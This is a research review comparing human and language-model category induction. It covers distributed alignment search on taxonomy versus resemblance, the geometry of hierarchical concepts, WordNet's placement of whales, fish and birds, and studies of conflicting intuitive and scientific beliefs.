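If all birds have some property, then penguins have it too, but people often don't apply this rule. *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (Sloman, 1998) reports five experiments on arguments such as "All electronic equipment has parts made of germanium, therefore all stereos do." People often failed to apply the rule even when they agreed that stereos are electronic equipment. They tended to judge the arguments by how similar the two categories were. Similarly, people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins.

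Children sometimes rely on category membership rather than resemblance when they extend a fact from one animal to another. Gelman and Markman tested this with tasks in which the two suggested different answers. In an example from Heit (2000), *Properties of inductive reasoning*, children learn a fact about a blackbird and decide whether it also holds for a bat, which looks similar, or for a flamingo, which doesn't. For biological facts, such as what the animal eats, the children preferred the flamingo. For visible properties such as texture, they chose at random or leaned towards the bat.

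The property can therefore change which grouping people use. Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, found that adults extended "has a liver with two chambers" to hawks more readily from chickens than from tigers, but extended "prefers to feed at night" more readily from tigers, because hawks and tigers both hunt. Only rated anatomical similarity predicted the anatomical inferences, while rated anatomical and behavioural similarity both predicted the behavioural ones.

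*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) uses whales to explain this finding. A new fact about arteries should carry over from bears to whales because both are mammals, while a new fact about how an animal attacks its food might carry over from tigers to eagles. Similarly, a fact about swimming might carry over from tuna to whales. "Daxable" suggests neither anatomy nor behaviour, so it doesn't bias the model towards one grouping, but it also leaves open which kind of similarity the model will assume.

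Even a made-up disease is not an entirely neutral property to ask about, because people can draw on what they know about how diseases spread. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) told people that two similar mammals had one disease and two dissimilar mammals had another, then asked which disease all other mammals were likely to have. Michigan students chose the dissimilar pair's disease 96% of the time, but the Itza' Maya chose it only 35% of the time. The Itza' were thinking about how the diseases spread. One participant favoured the disease of rats and mice over that of tapirs and squirrels, reasoning that rats and mice live close together and that tapirs and squirrels had probably caught theirs from a bat.

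### Four models and an invented property

Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether language models extend a property from a category to its members. They took 2,016 true pairs, such as bird and robin, from 44 categories in THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with category labels. For each category they added as many non-members as members, half of them the most similar and half the least similar.

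The two sets of pairs come from two measures of similarity. Word-sense similarity is based on the contexts in which words appear, with a separate vector for each meaning of a word, such as the animal "bat" and the baseball "bat". The other measure, SPoSE, gives each object 49 numbers that predict which of three objects, such as crow, sparrow and ship, people will pick as the odd one out. In SPoSE, the bee's similarity to "bird" is 0.92, higher than the pelican's (0.90) or the penguin's (0.82).

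The prompts took the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" An answer counted as correct if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" for a member of the category, or a lower one for a non-member. Guessing would score 0.50. The four models are small and far weaker than current ones.

| Model | Accuracy, word-sense set | Accuracy, SPoSE set | Correlation of "yes" with word-sense similarity | Correlation of "yes" with SPoSE similarity |
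| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Replacing "are daxable" with "have feps" in half the prompts changed accuracy by at most 0.01. When the two halves of a prompt named different properties, the models correctly preferred "no" 83% to 98% of the time, so their answers did not depend only on the two nouns.

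The correlations are weaker evidence for an effect of resemblance than they look, because a quarter of the pairs are non-members chosen for being dissimilar. If these are the least similar pairs, and members and non-members are equally similar in the rest, a model that answered perfectly by membership and ignored resemblance would show a correlation of about 0.43. None of the word-sense correlations is higher than that. The SPoSE correlations are, but the 0.43 would also rise if members were more similar to their category than the other non-members were.

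The accuracy scores are more informative. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy falls from 0.90 on one set to 0.85 on the other. Both sets contain the same true pairs, so the drop comes entirely from non-members, on which accuracy must be about 10 points lower. If the model rejected nearly all the dissimilar non-members in both sets, its accuracy on the similar ones was about 20 points lower. Non-members that people see as similar seem to cause more errors than non-members whose names appear in similar text.

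Comparing members with each other also shows an effect of resemblance. On average, all four models gave "yes" a higher probability for more similar members than for less similar ones, and the same was true of non-members. Gemma 2 9B's answers for "garden tool" illustrate the pattern, with similarity measured by SPoSE:

| | More similar | Less similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member | shovel, 0.99 | hose, 0.76 |
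| Non-member | spear, 0.55 | ham, 0.01 |

Membership still mattered more than similarity. The average for members was mostly above 0.5 whether or not they were similar, but the average for similar non-members was above 0.5 only for Llama 3 8B on the SPoSE set.

### Distributed alignment search

Rodriguez and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to look for the part of the representation that produces these answers. The method starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation, in this case that the model determines whether B is a kind of A, checks whether the two properties match, and answers "yes" if both are true. If so, some part of a representation should encode whether B is a kind of A, and transferring that part from one prompt to another should change the model's answer accordingly.

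1. Choose a base prompt, such as one about toys and orchids (correct answer "no"), and a source prompt, such as one about birds and robins (correct answer "yes").
2. Run the model on both and take the two representations at the same layer and word position.
3. Rotate both representations. A rotation turns the axes of the space without changing any distances, so a property that was spread over many numbers can line up with a few.
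4. Replace some of the base's rotated numbers with the source's, rotate back, and let the model finish the base prompt.
5. Count a success if the answer is now the one that the hypothesis predicts, here "yes".

As a formula, step 4 is

new h = R⁻¹[(1 − m) × R h_base + m × R h_source]

where R is the rotation and m is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each rotated number to swap.

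Suppose a representation has two numbers. The rotated axis (0.6, 0.8) encodes "is a kind of", and the rotated axis (−0.8, 0.6) encodes something else. The base is (−1.4, −0.2), which is (−1, 1) on the rotated axes, and the source is (−1.2, 3.4), which is (2, 3) on the rotated axes. Replacing the base's first rotated number with the source's gives (2, 1), which is (0.4, 2.2) after rotating back. Changing this one property therefore changes both of the original numbers.

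Training adjusts R, but not the model, so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer. Rodriguez and colleagues trained on 3,000 prompts and used the version of the method from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which also learns how many numbers to swap. Their measure, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on held-out prompts that give the predicted answer. A swap that did nothing would score about 0.50, because base and source have the same correct answer about half the time.

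Since the method involves training, it might create an effect instead of finding one. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained it to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no", and the scores were always lower. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that replacing the rotation with a sufficiently flexible non-linear map gives near-perfect scores even for models that cannot do the task. A rotation is much more limited, but it is still worth testing on a different kind of prompt from those used in training.

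Swaps at the premise noun ("birds") had little effect, but swaps at the last token of the conclusion noun ("robins") worked well in the middle layers, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B.

### Separating membership from resemblance

In one experiment, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the swap only on pairs like the shovel and the ham, for which membership and resemblance give the same answer. A swap that moved either property would succeed on these pairs. They then tested it on pairs like the hose and the spear, for which they give different answers. Scores fell substantially in all four models at every position they tried, so the swaps had relied more on resemblance than on membership.

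A probe trained only on animals that the folk and evolutionary classifications agree about could go wrong in the same way. It could pick up resemblance because that is easier to detect, even if the model also encodes kinship.

In another experiment, the training prompts included all four kinds of pair, so only membership fitted them all. The scores were still lower on the conflict pairs:

| Model | Word-sense set, all test pairs | Word-sense set, conflict pairs | SPoSE set, all test pairs | SPoSE set, conflict pairs |
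| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The table probably understates the difference, because the full test set seems to include the conflict pairs. In both the SPoSE and word-sense sets, the conflict and agreeing prompts add up to the full test set's 1,018 prompts (347 + 671 for SPoSE, and 482 + 536 for word-sense). If so, Gemma 2 9B scored about 0.94 on the agreeing pairs in both sets, compared with 0.67 on the conflict pairs for SPoSE and 0.85 for word-sense.

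Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models, because even a swap trained to follow category membership is sensitive to resemblance. Such entanglement would be the opposite of coexistence, which requires that researchers can change one without changing the other.

### What else could lower the scores

A simpler possible explanation for the drop is that the models get more of the conflict pairs wrong even without any intervention. Rodriguez and colleagues count successes against the correct answer, so a perfect swap, which always carried over the model's own judgment about the source prompt, would score the same as the model's ordinary accuracy on the source prompts. Gemma 2 9B's scores on the full test sets, 0.90 and 0.85, equal its ordinary accuracy, and the other models' scores are within 0.04 of theirs. A score of 0.67 on the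 conflict pairs may therefore mean only that Gemma 2 9B gets about 67% of them right.

This would still show that resemblance affects the answers, as the simple prompts already did, but not that the model stores membership and resemblance together. A model could encode them separately and combine them just before the layer where the swap takes place.

A fairly easy check would be to keep only the pairs that the model answers correctly without the swap. If the swap still failed more often on the conflict pairs, the evidence for entanglement would be much stronger. Rodriguez and colleagues used a filter like this in another experiment, where they reversed the question to "If robins are daxable, are birds?" Reversing the nouns doesn't change how similar they are, but it does change whether one is a kind of the other. They took swaps that had changed "no" to "yes" in the original order and repeated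 them with the nouns reversed. At the last token of the conclusion noun, the swap still produced "yes" in only 7–8% of cases for Gemma 2 9B, but in 71–77% for Gemma 2 2B. So in the larger model the swap probably carries more than resemblance, unless the rotation doesn't work on reversed prompts. The smaller model's figures fell to 22–27% with a different prompt, so they are weak evidence about the effect of its size.

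The swapped part might also encode the nouns themselves. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, found a part of a network that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, but that part turned out to consist of smaller parts that encoded the identity of each word. Moving the conclusion noun alone can't explain the results here, because putting only "robins" into a prompt about toys should leave the answer at "no". But the swap could move information about both nouns, and later layers could then compute the judgment.

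Finally, some conflict pairs may be hard for reasons unrelated to resemblance. People probably write "garden tools such as shovels" more often than "garden tools such as hoses", so a model has had more chances to learn that shovels are garden tools. The THINGS labels may also omit some true category members, and choosing the most similar supposed non-members would tend to pick them out.

There is good evidence that both category membership and resemblance influence these models' answers, but it falls well short of showing that the models cannot represent one without the other.

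### Recognising a bird without having seen the label

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested resemblance more literally, using images, in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*. They connected a language model to DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without any text. They left both models unchanged and trained only a small network between them, which turns the image model's output into vectors that the language model can take as input. In the strictest version, training included questions like "Is there a parrot in this image?" but never used the word "bird" or the names of the other 52 broad categories. They then tested whether the combined model could answer "Is there a bird in this image?" for new pictures.

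It could, which suggests that the language model supplied the knowledge that parrots are birds. Language models with random weights performed close to chance.

Xu and colleagues then changed which pictures went with which names. In one version they shuffled names within a category, so "crow" might go with pictures of penguins. In another they shuffled names across categories, so "crow" might go with pictures of kayaks. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B and use macro F1, which averages performance on the "yes" and "no" answers. Always giving the more common answer scores 39.2.

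| Pictures paired with each name | Score on broad categories never used in training |
| --- | --- |
| Correct pictures | 78.4 |
| Shuffled within a category | 79.8 |
| Shuffled across categories | 50.0 |

A model that applied the rule "if crow, then bird" would have done equally well in all three cases. Generalisation instead depended on the members of a category looking alike. The average similarity between pictures in a category was 0.27 with the correct pictures and 0.12 after the shuffle across categories. In two smaller Qwen3 models, broad categories whose members looked more alike also scored higher, but how well the language model had learned a category from text made no measurable difference.

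However, this may reflect the small network more than the language model, which was the same in all three cases and still encoded that crows are birds. When kayaks are called crows and hummus is called cardinals, the network may learn to make the language model answer "yes" correctly for each name without producing anything the language model treats as a crow. The study therefore shows that resemblance helps connect pictures with a taxonomy learned from text, but it doesn't show that the taxonomy itself depends on resemblance.

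Researchers could train on pictures of dolphins, tuna and cows without using the words "fish" or "mammal", then ask whether a new picture of a dolphin shows a fish or a mammal. The answer "mammal" would suggest that what the language model learned from text had outweighed the dolphin's resemblance to tuna.

### Replacing membership with folk and cladistic labels

The categories that Rodriguez and colleagues used cannot show whether a model follows folk or scientific taxonomy. They include "mammal", "bird", "insect" and "sea animal" but not "fish" or "reptile", and most of the 44 have nothing to do with animals. The labels also follow everyday usage. For example, a whale counts as a sea animal, and Gemma 2 9B extended the invented property from sea animals to whales with a probability of 0.99.

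The design could still work with different labels, but it would have to treat resemblance and folk classification as separate variables. Folk categories often contain animals that look quite different, such as the penguin and the robin, and they can depend on habitat. Coley and colleagues report that the Itza' separated the otter from similarly built relatives because it was the only aquatic mammal in the set.

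The simplest version would extend a property from one animal to several others. With the crocodile as the premise, four conclusions are enough to give each account its own prediction:

| Are these daxable too? | Looks like a crocodile | Everyday class | Kinship with the crocodile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| monitor lizard | yes | reptile | second, tied with the snake |
| snake | no | reptile | second, tied with the monitor lizard |
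| giant salamander | roughly | amphibian | most distant |
| pigeon | no | bird | closest |

"Yes" should be most probable for the monitor lizard and the salamander if resemblance determines the answers, for the monitor lizard and the snake if everyday class does, and for the pigeon only if kinship does. Keeping the crocodile as the premise also helps because Rips found that people extend properties more readily from typical animals than from untypical ones, while the typicality of the animal in the conclusion made no difference.

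Repeating this with other animals would avoid relying on a single case, such as the dolphin that one readout placed under fish. A regression could then estimate how much each of the three variables adds to the probability of "yes". DINOv2 would be a good source for the resemblance scores because it was trained without names. SPoSE is less suitable because people may use what they know about biology when they choose the odd one out of three animals. Distributed alignment search would be harder to adapt because it needs thousands of prompts, and folk and cladistic groupings disagree on few animals.

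A test could also vary the wording of the property. If a model extended "has a liver with two chambers" from crocodiles to pigeons but "prefers to feed at night" from crocodiles to monitor lizards, it would be shifting between groupings much as Heit and Rubinstein's participants did. A test that used only an invented property might miss this shift.

None of these tests can control what a model's training data contained about crocodiles and pigeons. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Taxonomies* that all studies using real animals have this limitation, and they use invented creatures instead.

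## How word statistics produce a hierarchy, and which one

In training text, "crow" appears near "bird" far more often than near "furniture". Patterns like this may be enough to arrange a model's word vectors into a hierarchy, even if no part of the model is specialised for classification. Whether that hierarchy is folk, Linnaean or cladistic would then depend on which animals people mention together.

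### Narrower categories at right angles to broader ones

Park and colleagues explain the hierarchy differently, starting from what a category vector ought to do. Adding an "animal" vector to a model's final representation should make animal words more probable as the next word, but it should not favour cows over crows. A model's preference between two next words is

log [P(cow) / P(crow)] = h · (g_cow − g_crow)

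where h is the final representation and g is the output vector that the model stores for each word. Adding an animal vector a to h changes this by a · (g_cow − g_crow), which is zero only if cow and crow have the same score along a. From this requirement Park and colleagues prove that, for any category inside a broader one,

(narrow − broad) · broad = 0

So "bird" is "animal" plus a component at right angles to it. With invented numbers, "animal" might be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" (2, 0, 1). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to "animal". "Bird" and "mammal" still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the animal component.

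Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B and got similar results for Llama 3 8B. In one test, they added a contrast between two broad categories to the final representation and calculated how the log-odds changed for words from those categories and for words from two narrower ones.

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change for the narrower contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
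| plant to animal | 5.13 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 | crystal to food | 0.38 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 | athlete to player | −0.15 |

The averages fit the theory well, but individual words vary a lot. The standard deviation for mammal to reptile is 1.22, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile can easily change by a factor of three. Park and colleagues estimated and tested the vectors on the same words, and they estimated them by searching for directions along which the members of a category score alike. Both choices make small changes in the right-hand column more likely.

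The evidence for the right angles themselves is better. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* both objected that nonsense categories also produce right angles, and Park agreed in a reply that nesting alone is enough to produce them. If one list is "dog, sandwich, running" and another contains those words plus "France, scientist, diamond", the method gives a right angle whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the narrower list was no longer entirely inside the broader one. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words. This is fairly good evidence that Gemma's output vectors reflect WordNet's categories.

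The right angles appear only after a transformation that makes the output vectors vary equally in every direction, and they disappear under ordinary distances. Sakata and colleagues note that the method is also limited to the output layer and single-token words.

### A hierarchy from counts of neighbouring words

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that the same geometry would appear without any such requirement. They counted how often pairs of nouns occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs, and compared each count with chance:

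M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability of the pair, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of the two words. M is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times that often. It is never more than 2. A co-occurrence matrix is a table of M for every pair of words.

This matrix largely determines the vectors of word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. Training word2vec roughly amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match M. Nava and Wyart calculated the vectors directly from M, without training.

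Their main assumption is that M depends only on how many "is a kind of" links separate two words in WordNet, and that it falls as the number of links rises. On average this holds. They fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 d)

where d is the number of links. It gives 0.57 for words one link apart, such as "bird" and "animal", 0.17 for two links and 0.05 for three. Individual pairs scatter around these averages, and the theory ignores the scatter.

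### Why broad splits come first

The theory concerns the eigenvectors of the matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern of scores, one for each word, that changes only in size when the matrix multiplies it. The factor by which it changes is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector becomes one coordinate of the word vectors, and those with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the differences between words.

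Nava and Wyart illustrate this with a small tree:

```
organism
├─ plant
│  ├─ flower
│  └─ tree
└─ animal
   ├─ bird
   └─ fish
```

Swapping "flower" with "tree", or the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch, leaves every distance in the tree unchanged. This symmetry can be used to prove that the eigenvectors come in two kinds. One kind gives the same score to all words at the same level. The other contrasts the two sides of a single fork and gives every word outside that fork a score of zero.

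They then prove that the main contrast at a higher fork has an eigenvalue at least as large as the main contrast at any lower fork. The calculation for a tall branch contains the calculation for a shorter one as its top-left corner, and extending a symmetric matrix in this way cannot reduce its largest eigenvalue. For the seven-word tree, the fitted curve gives these leading eigenvalues:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
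| --- | --- |
| all seven words have the same sign | 3.5 |
| plants against animals | 2.7 |
| flower against tree | 1.8 |
| bird against fish | 1.8 |

Word vectors with only a few coordinates would therefore separate plants from animals before separating birds from fish. The proof requires a perfectly regular tree. Real taxonomies are irregular, so the theory can only describe them approximately.

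### Tests in word2vec and Gemma 2B

To test the order of the splits, Nava and Wyart drew regular 15-word trees from WordNet. Only 21 starting words had enough descendants, and the researchers sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. They measured how much the leading k patterns in the actual word vectors overlapped with the k patterns the theory predicts. Perfect overlap scores 1, and random patterns would score k/15 on average.

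The word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors both scored well above a control that shuffled vectors across the vocabulary. They also scored above a stricter control that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree, so the positions of the words in the tree mattered. With seven-word trees, the number of starting words rose to 144, and most of these also scored above the stricter control.

Nava and Wyart tested the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using each word alone as the prompt. The match scored above the controls but far below the match for the output vectors. They did not search for the best setting, so another layer or a full sentence as the prompt might do better. Still, the theory has the least support in the layers where a model would compute whether a disease of salmon affects dolphins.

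They also repeated Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors they built from the fitted curve and the WordNet tree, without a language model. The narrower categories were again nearly at right angles to the broader ones, but not when the broader category was a random one.

### Where the two accounts differ

Park and colleagues derive the right angles from the purpose of category vectors, and in their theory the angles are exact in the ideal case. Nava and Wyart treat the right angles as a by-product of word counts and expect them to be only approximate, even without noise. Nava and Wyart's account also predicts the order of the splits and the same geometry in word2vec, neither of which follows from Park and colleagues' argument.

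This makes the word-count account more convincing, but it doesn't establish how Gemma acquired its geometry, because the theory covers word2vec and not the training of modern language models. The artificial vectors are limited evidence for the account because they were built to contain WordNet's tree. They do show that right angles arise whenever similarity falls with distance in a tree, so right angles alone are weak evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. Both accounts could also be partly right, since a model might acquire the geometry from word counts and then use it to choose words.

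Park and colleagues' argument applies equally to any nested categories, so it would work whether birds are placed inside reptiles or beside them. If word counts create the hierarchy, however, they also help determine which hierarchy the model learns.

### Where WordNet puts whales, fish, birds and reptiles

Both papers take WordNet as the correct hierarchy. Its animal entries come from a hand-written file, Princeton University's *noun.animal* (2011). The table shows how WordNet places the disputed groups and which classifications would match each placement.

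| Group | Place in WordNet | Agrees with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| whales and dolphins | mammals | Linnaean and cladistic |
| fish | "aquatic vertebrates", separate from land vertebrates | folk and Linnaean |
| birds | vertebrates, separate from reptiles | folk and Linnaean |
| reptiles | vertebrates, without birds | folk and Linnaean |

If folk groups are again based on appearance, only Linnaean classification agrees with all four placements. WordNet has an entry for amniotes, the clade of reptiles, birds and mammals, but the part of the hierarchy that Park and colleagues used does not group the three together as amniotes.

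WordNet is less consistent below the level of class. Its links, as republished in the ConceptNet database's page *toothed whale*, make the dolphin a toothed whale and therefore a whale. But its definition of "whale", which is repeated in its Danish counterpart DanNet, is one of the larger cetaceans, and that would leave out most dolphins. DanNet also links its entry to the Danish word *hvalfisk*, literally "whale fish".

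ConceptNet groups whales, seals and sea cows under *aquatic mammal*, a category that WordNet defines by habitat. These animals took to the water separately, so the group is polyphyletic. WordNet's file records that seals belong to the order Carnivora, with dogs and bears, but its "is a kind of" link puts them under "aquatic mammal". The file also lists the narwhal and the beluga in the same family, but classes the narwhal as a whale and the beluga as a dolphin.

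A good score against WordNet cannot show that a model encodes cladistic relationships. WordNet's bird, reptile and mammal groups are equally far apart, so placing crocodiles nearer to pigeons than to cows would not raise a model's score, and placing them nearer to pigeons than to lizards would lower it. The disputed animals are also few, so a model could score well however it classified them.

The animal illustrations in Park and colleagues' paper have the same limitation. Park and colleagues found WordNet's animal categories unintuitive, so they instead asked ChatGPT-4 for lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects. These are the familiar classes from older textbooks.

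Their formula could provide a fairer test. The difference "bird − reptile" should be at right angles to "reptile" if a model encodes birds as a kind of reptile, and should have a negative cosine with it if the model encodes the two as separate kinds of animal. For example, the cosine is −0.32 when "reptile" is (2, 0, 1) and "bird" is (2, 1, 0). However, the reptile vector is hard to estimate. A list of lizards, snakes and crocodiles might produce a vector for scaly animals, which would exclude birds even if the model also encoded their ancestry.

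### How the preparation of the data hides rival classifications

Nava and Wyart's theory requires a tree in which each word has one parent, but WordNet sometimes gives a word two. For example, it lists "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal". In these cases, Nava and Wyart kept the parent with the longest path to the top of the hierarchy. "Domestic animal" is one link below "animal", while "canine" lies below carnivores, placental mammals and several other groups, so their tree keeps "dog" under "canine" and drops its link to "domestic animal".

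This rule will usually favour the scientific classification over the everyday one because biologists have named so many levels, while everyday groups such as "pet" and "marine animal" tend to sit directly under "animal". Park and colleagues also used a single parent for each category when they tested for right angles.

Nava and Wyart also removed words without one clearly preferred meaning, which reduced their list from 17,566 words to 11,735. This makes sense because a count for "seal" would mix the animal with the seal on an envelope. But some of these words have one everyday and one scientific meaning. WordNet lists "carnivore" both as a member of the order Carnivora and as any flesh-eating animal, with *Tyrannosaurus* as its example, and the filter can keep at most one of these meanings.

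Even words that pass both filters can belong to a rival grouping. "Dolphin" and "tuna" are far apart in WordNet, so the fitted curve predicts an M close to zero. If the two words occur together more often because both animals live in the sea and end up in the same nets, the excess becomes part of the scatter that the theory leaves out. The theory's success is therefore not evidence that text contains only one classification of animals.

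The co-occurrence counts could help to settle this. Researchers could measure the distances between the same few hundred animals on a folk tree, a Linnaean tree and a cladistic tree, see which tree best predicts M, and then check whether adding a second tree improves the prediction. The test would be worth repeating on novels or conversations, because Wikipedia has an article on the biology of almost every familiar animal and probably leans towards science.

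### Dolphin, cow, penguin and hen

A similarity matrix for just four animals can contain two classifications at once. The dolphin and the cow are mammals, and the penguin and the hen are birds. The dolphin and the penguin live at sea, and the cow and the hen live on land. Suppose each animal has a similarity of 1 with itself, and two animals have a similarity of 0.5 if they share a class, 0.3 if they share a habitat, and 0 otherwise.

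| | dolphin | cow | penguin | hen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dolphin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| cow | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| penguin | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| hen | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |

The matrix has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern | dolphin | cow | penguin | hen | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all alike | + | + | + | + | 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 |
| class | + | + | − | − | 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 |
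| habitat | + | − | + | − | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| remainder | + | − | − | + | 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |

Class and habitat lie along perpendicular directions. Each animal's coordinate along a direction is, in magnitude, half the square root of that direction's eigenvalue, which gives ±0.55 for class and ±0.45 for habitat. The dolphin is therefore closer to the cow than to the penguin, but a linear probe could recover either grouping perfectly. Setting the habitat coordinate to zero would leave the class coordinate unchanged.

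If the similarities were 0.3 for class and 0.5 for habitat, the two eigenvalues would swap and the dolphin would be closer to the penguin. The text therefore determines whether class or habitat has the larger eigenvalue. The vectors can keep both directions, but with only two coordinates they would lose the one with the smaller eigenvalue.

The example assumes that class and habitat have separate, additive effects, each with the same strength for every pair. It leaves out all other reasons animal names appear together, such as farms, zoos and recipes, and how a sentence affects a word's meaning. It also doesn't show which direction a language model would use to answer a question. As in other tests with dolphins and cows, the class direction could be either Linnaean or cladistic.

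The most important assumption is that each class has one animal in each habitat. Replacing the penguin and the hen with a tuna and a trout removes this balance, because the two fish share both class and habitat. With the original values of 0.5 and 0.3, the largest contrast now separates mammals from fish but gives the two mammals different positions. If the cow is at 1, the dolphin is at 0.68 and both fish are at −0.45. Swapping the two values, with the cow still at 1, moves the dolphin to 0.36 and the fish to −0.26, so the dolphin is about halfway between the cow and the fish.

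No direction in this second example represents habitat alone or class alone. The case of whales is close to this unbalanced example because hardly any fish live on land. A study of only whales, land mammals and fish might find the two classifications blended in a model that would separate them if the study also included penguins and hens.

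## Whether one model can hold two conflicting taxonomies

Text can support two groupings of the same animals, as the example of the dolphin, cow, penguin and hen showed, but a model trained on that text might keep only one. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people, who form everyday ideas about nature as children and later learn scientific ideas that contradict them.

### Students are slower when science contradicts intuition

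Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, with five concepts in each and four statements per concept. Intuition and science agree about half of the statements and disagree about the other half. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, who used the same method, give four examples about kinship:

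| | Scientifically true | Scientifically false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intuitively true | Humans are more closely related to apes than monkeys | Apes are more closely related to monkeys than humans |
| Intuitively false | Whales are more closely related to humans than fish | Whales are more closely related to plants than fish |

If scientific knowledge replaces the older belief, the statement about whales and humans should be no harder than the others, but if the older belief survives, it should cause errors and slower answers. The table shows the 2011 results for four of the ten subjects.

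| Subject | Correct, intuition agrees | Correct, intuition conflicts | Time, intuition agrees | Time, intuition conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 2.83 s | 3.35 s |
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 3.53 s | 4.13 s |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 3.67 s | 3.77 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.80 s | 3.97 s |

The students were less accurate and slower on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects, although the delay was statistically significant in only eight. Evolution is a poor test of whether old beliefs survive, because the students' 47% accuracy is about what guessing would give, and many of them may never have learned the science.

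Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger version in 2012. The 150 students took almost half a second longer on the conflicting statements, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*, and the conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts.

### Does the delay show that the old belief survives?

Scientific American raises the possibility that people may learn counterintuitive facts less firmly, but notes that the students with the highest scores in 2012 were especially slow on the conflicting statements. However, *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations* (Shtulman and Legare, 2020) found that students who had taken more science and mathematics courses judged counterintuitive statements slightly faster.

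Scientific expertise clearly doesn't eliminate the delay, which Shtulman and Harrington measured at 0.46 seconds for science professors, 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for other older adults. The differences were not statistically significant, but there were only ten science professors, so expertise could still reduce the delay considerably.

Another possible explanation is that the words in counterintuitive statements appear together less often. Shtulman and Legare tested this with 134 students and statements about life and matter, such as "grass is alive" and "fire is alive". For each statement, they calculated the percentage of documents mentioning the subject that also contain the predicate. "Alive" appeared in 0.52% of documents that mention grass and 0.61% of those that mention fire. They also asked students to rate how well each subject fits an intuitive theory, for example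 whether it moves on its own. The ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy and 26% of the variation in speed, compared with 10% and 5% for the document percentages.

Word association, then, is probably not the main cause in people. We can infer less from this about language models, because they learn much subtler patterns than whether two words appear in the same document. Shtulman and Legare note that a subtler measure of association might capture part of the intuitive theory as well.

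Students might also hesitate because they have to work out which sense of a word the question uses. Shtulman and Legare reject this explanation, partly because scientists show the same delay. Such ambiguity would be a serious problem for "Is a whale a fish?", since Dupré argues that "fish" isn't a scientific term, but less of a problem for questions about kinship.

The best evidence that old beliefs survive comes from people with Alzheimer's disease. Shtulman and Harrington describe a study in which patients tended to judge the sun and the wind alive and plants not alive, as young children do, while healthy people of the patients' age did not. This is a little like an intervention on a model, because the older answers return when the disease impairs access to the newer ones. But the patients may have worked out their answers from what moves, rather than recalled old beliefs. Shtulman and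 Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, argue that intuitive and scientific theories coexist, but accept that errors and delays are only indirect evidence.

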